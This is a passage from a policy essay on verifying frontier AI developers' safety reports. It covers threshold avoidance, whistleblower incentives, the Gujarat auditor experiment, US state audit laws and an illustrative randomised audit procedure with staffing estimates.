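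AI laws use thresholds of the same kind. A developer planning a training run of 1.05 × 10^26 operations could escape the American state laws by making the run 5 percent smaller, and would probably lose little in capability. If a law counted only the main training run, the developer could also shift computation to later stages of training.

The leading developers are unlikely to hold back in this way, because they compete to build the most capable models. A company with revenue of $490 million has more reason to adjust. It could delay the duties of a large frontier developer for a year by postponing one contract until January. It couldn't avoid those duties by splitting in two, because the laws count affiliates' revenue.

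A vague definition can let companies avoid a law without changing what they do. New York's hiring law applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human decisions. A researcher quoted in NYSSCPA's *New York City's Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (2024) said this gave employers "almost unlimited discretion" to decide whether the law covered them. Gerchick et al. (2025) searched for every published bias audit and found them for only about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report suggests that nearly all of them use software in hiring. Many may have had no duty to publish an audit, but an agency that reviews only published audits can't tell which companies did.

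The thresholds in AI laws are numbers, so they are easier to check. Companies that train large models but claim to fall below a threshold could file a short statement of their computing use and revenue, which the regulator could compare with cloud bills and audited accounts. DeBacker and colleagues could detect avoidance statistically because they had about 130,000 annual returns from corporations with $7 million to $13 million in assets. Perhaps a handful of AI companies will be near a threshold, so the regulator should check each of them.

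A sudden jump in scrutiny also gives companies more reason to stay below the threshold than a gradual increase would. Legislators could let the regulator audit developers just below the threshold with a probability of, for example, 30 percent each year. A developer that shrank a training run by 5 percent to get below the threshold could then still be audited.

### Audits compared with tips

Employees may know about a deleted or badly designed test without having to search for it. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a survey of members of the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, covered 2,402 frauds they had investigated. Tips exposed 43 percent of these frauds, and more than half of the tips came from employees. Internal audits exposed 15 percent. External audits exposed about 2 percent, even though 83 percent of the organisations had external audits of their accounts.

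Most of these cases involved people stealing from their employer, and only 6 percent involved false financial statements. External auditors look for errors large enough to distort a company's accounts, so they have little reason to notice a typical theft.

A false safety report is more like a fraud committed on a company's behalf. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) examines 216 alleged frauds of this kind from 1996 to 2004 at American companies with more than $750 million in assets. Employees exposed 17 percent of them, the media and regulators outside the financial markets 13 percent each, auditors 10 percent, and the SEC 7 percent.

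Employees therefore lead here too, but by a much smaller margin. The auditors' share rose from 6 to 24 percent after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, when a new standard gave them more responsibility for detecting fraud. Auditors may have found more because they had to look harder, but the scandals had probably also made everyone more suspicious.

Neither study shows how likely an audit is to expose a fraud. They record who first exposed each known fraud, and leave out undiscovered frauds and those that the prospect of an audit prevented. They also provide little evidence about audits designed to catch false claims. ACFE found that frauds at organisations with surprise audits caused median losses 50 percent lower than frauds elsewhere, and were detected in half the time. Those organisations may have had better controls in general, so the surprise audits may explain only part of the difference.

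Whistleblowers take a large risk. In 82 percent of the cases where Dyck and colleagues could identify the employee who exposed the fraud, the employee alleged being fired, forced out or given significantly different duties. A 2002 law gave employees of listed companies some protection, but the researchers found no evidence that it led more of them to come forward. Their data ended in 2004, so they could have missed a slower effect.

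Money seems to have made more difference. Under the federal False Claims Act, people who expose fraud against the government can receive 15 to 30 percent of what it recovers. These rewards are most often available in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) found that employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in healthcare, compared with 14 percent in other industries. The study adjusted for some other differences between industries, but could not vary the rewards themselves. Its summary adds that the rewards do not seem to have led to an excessive number of frivolous lawsuits.

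California's SB 53 lets certain employees sue over retaliation, but this evidence suggests that protection alone may not persuade many of them to come forward. Copying the False Claims Act would not help much while the fines are so small. A reward of 15 to 30 percent of a $1 million fine is $150,000 to $300,000, which may be less than an employee would lose if the scandal reduced the value of her company stock. A fixed minimum reward worth several years' pay would be a stronger incentive. It would also attract some weak or malicious tips, so the regulator would need staff to check them before acting.

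Tips help only if they reach someone who can act on them. The New York City agency that enforced the hiring law relied mainly on complaints, but when the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline, 75 percent of the calls never reached the agency. An AI regulator could make similar test calls. It should also offer several ways to report, since ACFE found that whistleblowers now use online forms and email more than the telephone.

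Regular audits can help protect people who send tips. If a regulator contacts a developer only after a complaint, managers will know that somebody has talked, and may guess who. If the regulator audits every developer each year, and always selects some claims by judgement and others at random, it can include the claim named in a tip among those selected by judgement without giving a reason. Keeping that claim out of the random sample also prevents the tip from distorting the estimate of how many claims are false.

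## Who should choose the sample and carry out the audit?

Illinois will let AI developers choose and pay their own auditors. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat showed that this arrangement can work badly, and that audits can improve a lot when someone else picks the auditor, pays the fee and rechecks the results.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, Gujarat has required many of its most polluting factories to commission an environmental audit every year. The auditor visits three times, measures air and water pollution, and sends a report to the state's pollution regulator. The rules for auditors looked strict. The regulator recertified auditors every two years, no audit firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and an auditor caught filing false reports could lose its certificate.

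In practice, plants could shop for a lenient auditor. They reported paying about 24,000 rupees (nearly $500) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements they reported.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment, run with the regulator, that tested a different system on 473 plants. About half the plants, chosen at random, kept the old system. At the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat fee of 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay also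 depended on how closely their readings matched the repeated ones. The least accurate quarter earned 35,000 rupees per audit, and the most accurate half earned 52,500.

Under the old system, 29 percent of audits falsely reported pollution below the legal limit, often only just below it. The new system cut such false reports by 80 percent and the average gap between reported and true pollution by 50 to 70 percent.

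About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that plants with assigned auditors polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for extreme violations, so these plants risked the worst penalties if their auditors reported honestly.

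In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. These firms reported more truthfully at the plants assigned to them than at the plants that had hired them, so better auditors don't explain the result.

The experiment can't show which of the changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. They argue that the changes depend on one another. An auditor could take a higher fee and still skip the measurements if nobody rechecked them. Rechecks would achieve little if plants could still hire auditors known for leniency. Assigning auditors would not help if the fee didn't cover the cost of the work.

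Under Gujarat's old rules, certification, limits on repeat audits and the threat of losing a licence did not keep auditors honest. New AI audit laws rely mostly on similar protections. They also forbid fees that depend on the audit's result, but a developer that dislikes a result can still hire a different auditor the next year. AI auditors may behave better than Gujarat's did, since they will have few clients, all of them famous, and a scandal could ruin an auditor, but they will still have the same reason to please their clients.

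Parts of the experiment would be hard to copy. The engineering colleges could check the auditors' readings by putting the same instruments in the same chimneys. A second examiner can regrade a model's answers or reread a log, but no instrument can measure whether a developer's safeguards are adequate. If auditors' pay depended on agreeing with a second examiner about such questions, they might give the answer they expected most examiners to give. Paying auditors for accuracy therefore suits test scores and logs better than matters of judgement. Random assignment also requires several qualified firms, which may not exist yet for frontier AI.

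### Public examiners, private firms or insurers?

Government examiners don't depend on developers for their fees. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compared nine systems for auditing industries, including civil aviation, medical software and online platforms. They divided the work into designing the audit, collecting the evidence and judging it. Public bodies are heavily involved in all three tasks for aircraft. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the security evidence, and the government assesses those auditors.

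Governments tended to do more of the auditing themselves where the information was sensitive, checking it was expensive, the risks were uncertain and an accident could badly hurt outsiders. They also did more in industries with only a few large firms. Frontier AI has all of these features. Stein and colleagues therefore recommend that public bodies take part directly in the model tests most important to safety, especially those that need access to a model's inner workings. Private auditors under public oversight could check governance and security, and run tests that need only ordinary access to the model.

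This is a sensible division, but the nine cases are weak evidence for it. The study describes what governments do, without measuring which systems work best. It assumes that audits are effective when the auditor's strengths match the industry's risks. Governments may also have taken over some audits because of a past disaster or political pressure.

Brundage and colleagues prefer a market of private auditors, both commercial and non-profit, partly because governments may lack the necessary expertise and staff. They want disclosure of auditors' financial ties, standard contracts that stop developers from shopping for a friendly auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and the industry. They also call for an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and for urgent study of alternatives to payment by the audited company.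 Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that test AI models or certify products, such as METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, which could gain business from a private market.

Their four levels of assurance apply whether the auditor is public or private. They recommend the lowest level as a baseline for frontier AI, and the next level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At that second level, the auditor sees more confidential information, relies less on the company's statements and examines the company as a whole. A government examiner who received only summaries written by the developer would provide little assurance, even if she selected them at random.

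AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that developers should have to buy liability insurance, because an insurer loses its own money if it misjudges the risk, which gives it a reason to examine developers carefully. An insurer could make random audits a condition of cover. It could often refuse to pay if the developer had lied in its application, which would further penalize the developer but could also leave victims without compensation.

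However, an insurer's losses stop at the limit of the policy. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $50 billion of damage, and the policy covers $1 billion. The expected damage is $50 million a year, but the insurer's expected loss is only $1 million, so it would not pay more than that each year for audits, even if they removed the risk completely. Insurers therefore have more reason to check for common, moderate harms than for the catastrophes that the American AI laws address. They also have little reason to correct a false statement that doesn't affect the claims they pay.

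A developer's own internal auditors could do much of the routine checking. They already know the systems and could, for example, check the filter's logs every week, the register of tests every month and the safety committee's minutes twice a year. They are less likely to hide problems if they report to the board rather than to the managers whose work they check, but the company still employs them.

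An outside examiner can use the internal auditors' work without having to trust it. Suppose the auditors carried out 1,000 checks in a year. The examiner could repeat a random 59 of them. If she agreed with every result, she could be confident that fewer than 5 percent of the 1,000 were wrong, and spend her time on claims that need more expertise. If she disagreed with several, she would have to do the routine checks herself.

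The regulator should draw the sample, whoever carries out the audit. This takes very little staff time and prevents a friendly auditor from choosing the easiest records. An auditor could still judge the sampled records leniently, which is why the Gujarat reforms also changed who hired, paid and rechecked the auditors.

### Requirements and pledges in late 2026

No American law or pledge yet combines these protections. The table covers two laws and a bill.

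| Measure | Must developers have an audit? | Who selects the auditor? | Who selects the records? | Can selection be random? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028 | The developer | Probably the auditor | Yes, but the law doesn't require it |
| California SB 813 | No | The company that wants an audit | The law doesn't say | Yes, but the law doesn't require it |
| New York S10373 (a bill in committee) | Yes, every year | The developer; from 2029, only from an accredited list | Probably the auditor | Yes, and the state office could probably require it |

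In Illinois, the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer except a fee that doesn't depend on the audit's result, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, which describes the bill as it stood before the governor signed it. Wilson Sonsini explains that the developer must give the auditor all the material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents, but may impose security and confidentiality rules. The auditor can therefore probably ask for a random selection of test runs, though a dispute over security rules could delay access.

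Law firms describe the scope of the Illinois audit differently. Levi and colleagues write that it covers the developer's internal controls and its obligations under the Act. DLA Piper (2026) says it covers only the section on frontier AI frameworks. Under the narrower reading, an auditor might have to check whether a developer followed its framework, but not whether it reported every incident.

The auditor must state whether the developer has "substantially complied". According to Levi and colleagues, the auditor has to explain each deviation only if the developer has not substantially complied. One false claim among the 60 in a developer's report might therefore never appear in the audit report. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it, and send the report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

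Illinois could move closer to the Gujarat system without raising taxes. The agency may already charge large frontier developers fees to cover the cost of administering the Act. The legislature could amend the Act so that similar fees pay for auditors whom the agency assigns.

It is less clear who would do the work, because few organisations can both evaluate frontier models and test controls. Organisations such as METR already do the first and accounting firms already do the second, so Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) overstate the problem a little when they write, in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, that the Illinois statute "describes a profession that does not exist."

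California has begun to regulate AI auditors but doesn't require developers to hire one. SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026, requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations". The bill's text, as given in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), allows these organizations to charge the companies they assess market rates, as long as payment doesn't depend on the result. Applicants must describe their methods, so the agency could favour those that select records at random.

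*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls the framework voluntary. A company's main legal reason to use it is that a court may consider an audit done under the state's standards if someone sues over harm from an AI system. The court doesn't have to accept the audit as proof that the company was careful.

A companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may sell audits of the controls that companies need to comply with state law, according to the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors may not seek or accept a job with a company while auditing it, and the public can report misconduct. The summary includes no rules on how auditors select records.

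Of these measures, the New York bill comes closest to a check on safety reports. Its text, in Smith Moses' *Require Outside AI Audits*, would require an outside verifier to compare a developer's statements about catastrophic risk with the verifier's own findings. The verifier would also check whether the developer's redactions were lawful. The verifier, rather than the developer, would publish a summary. The state office could require anything reasonably necessary for the integrity and quality of the verification, which might include random selection. Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the bill in May 2026, and it has not passed.

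Other governments are considering licensed verifiers. According to AI Frontiers, the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would require the largest developers to hire licensed organisations to audit how they manage risk. Connecticut has authorised a pilot with up to five such organisations. AI Frontiers criticises these proposals because developers would typically select and pay their examiners.

In September 2026, six technology companies signed a White House accord that provides for an external auditor. According to the Associated Press, the companies would "self-police" under it. The same month, Anthropic committed to admitting embedded outside evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match this. It is unclear who will select the auditors and evaluators, who will choose the records they see, or whether they will be allowed to sample records at random. Since both arrangements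 are voluntary, the companies will presumably have a large say in all three.

Embedded evaluators could make random checks much easier. An evaluator who already works inside the company and has access to its systems could draw five log entries at random every morning, whereas a visiting team would have to learn the systems first. But the developer could ask her to leave if it disliked her findings, unless a contract or a law protected her position. She should also send her findings to someone outside the company before the company can edit them.

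### One possible audit, step by step

The following audit is an illustration, with guessed dates, staff numbers and costs, and no existing law requires an audit in this form. One developer's report contains 60 claims, divided as before into 12 key claims and 48 others. Examiners check all 12 key claims and eight of the others, drawn at random.

The regulator's staff check the claims about dangerous capabilities, because those claims involve the most sensitive information. A private firm checks the claims about governance and security. The regulator chooses the firm at random from those with no recent business ties to the developer, and pays it with fees from all developers.

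On March 1, the developer files its report, along with a numbered list of the report's claims and a list of the records behind each one. It also files its full register of tests and the log of jobs run on its computers, so that examiners can look for tests missing from the report. Finally, it sends a digital fingerprint of every record. The regulator combines the fingerprints into a single code and publishes that code, which makes any later change to the set of records detectable without revealing the records.

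The regulator then marks the 12 key claims and numbers the others from 1 to 48. It also chooses a long secret number and publishes that number's fingerprint, so it can't change the secret number later. Finally, it announces which public random number it will use. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, for example, has run a service that publishes a new random number every minute. The regulator might name the one due at noon on March 8.

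When that number appears, a computer combines it with the regulator's secret number and each claim's number to produce a new code for each of the 48 claims. The eight claims with the lowest codes form the sample. The regulator can't steer the draw because it fixed its secret number before the public number existed, and the developer can't work out the result without the secret number. After the audit, the regulator reveals the secret number, and anyone can repeat the calculation to check that it selects the same eight claims.

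The regulator must use the public number it announced and must disclose any draw it abandons. Otherwise it could keep drawing until it got a sample it liked. The same method can set the dates of surprise visits.

On March 10, the examiners arrive. They work at the developer's offices, on offline computers, and can read the records but not change them. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing some information to only part of the team, under a strict confidentiality agreement. Two examiners with security clearance, for example, might be the only ones to read the model's answers about biological weapons.

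The developer has two working days to produce each record an examiner requests. If it can't, the examiners treat the claim as unproven unless they find other evidence. This deadline keeps the developer from using its security rules to delay the audit until the model is obsolete.

The examiners' notes would be valuable to a thief because they describe a frontier model's weaknesses, so they stay in a locked system at the developer's offices, under the regulator's control. The regulator receives the examiners' conclusions and digital fingerprints of the records that support them. The developer must keep those records for five years so that a court can later use the fingerprints to confirm that the files are the same.

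Suppose that by the end of May the examiners have accepted 18 of the 20 claims and rejected two. A separate team then rechecks a random part of their work. In Gujarat, a 20 percent recheck was enough to change auditors' behaviour, but each auditor there took many readings. Here, a 20 percent recheck would cover about four of the 18 accepted claims. If the examiners had wrongly accepted two of the 18, four rechecks would have only a 41 percent chance of including at least one of them. The second team therefore rechecks nine, which raises the chance to 76 percent.

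The regulator mixes the two rejected claims in with the nine that passed and withholds the first team's conclusions, so the second team can't assume that every claim it receives has already passed. If the teams disagree, a senior examiner who worked on neither review decides what further evidence they need.

In June, the developer gets two weeks to correct factual errors in the draft findings, a step that Brundage and colleagues also recommend. The developer can show, for example, that an examiner misread a log, but it can't rewrite its own report.

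The regulator publishes the results in July, with separate figures for the key claims and the randomly chosen ones. It pools the random claims from all the developers it audits, because eight claims from one company would give only a very rough error rate. It also lists what the examiners could not check and why, and describes each false claim in as much detail as security allows. If a description would help someone build a weapon, the regulator can publish only the claim's subject and the fact that it was false.

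The next table estimates the staff time, where one person-week is one person working for a week.

| Task | Person-weeks |
|---|---|
| Learning the developer's systems and agreeing on security | 20 |
| Checking 12 key claims, at four weeks each | 48 |
| Checking eight random claims, at two weeks each | 16 |
| Searching logs by computer and testing the search tools | 24 |
| Two surprise visits | 8 |
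| Rechecking 11 claims, at two weeks each | 22 |
| Legal work, the developer's reply and publication | 22 |
| Total | 160 |

At 44 working weeks a year, this is about 3.6 full-time jobs. If each costs $400,000 a year including overheads, staff would cost about $1.5 million per audit. Another $500,000 for computing, secure equipment and travel would bring the total to the $2 million assumed in earlier examples.

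Auditing six developers would take about 22 full-time staff, plus managers and people to investigate tips. If each key claim took eight weeks to check instead of four, the number would rise to about 28. Stein and colleagues think a public body in a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the EU may need hundreds of employees, though they call their estimates rough. Those employees would also develop new tests and evaluate models directly, whereas the examiners in this illustration would mainly check what developers have already reported.

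Recruiting 22 suitable people may be harder than paying them. The examiners need to understand model evaluations well enough to notice a misleading one, and people with that skill can usually earn more at a developer. A regulator could borrow specialists from universities or other agencies for a few weeks at a time, and train accountants to check minutes, logs and access records. It should still keep some technical experts on its permanent staff, because without them it can't tell whether its private auditors have judged the evidence well.
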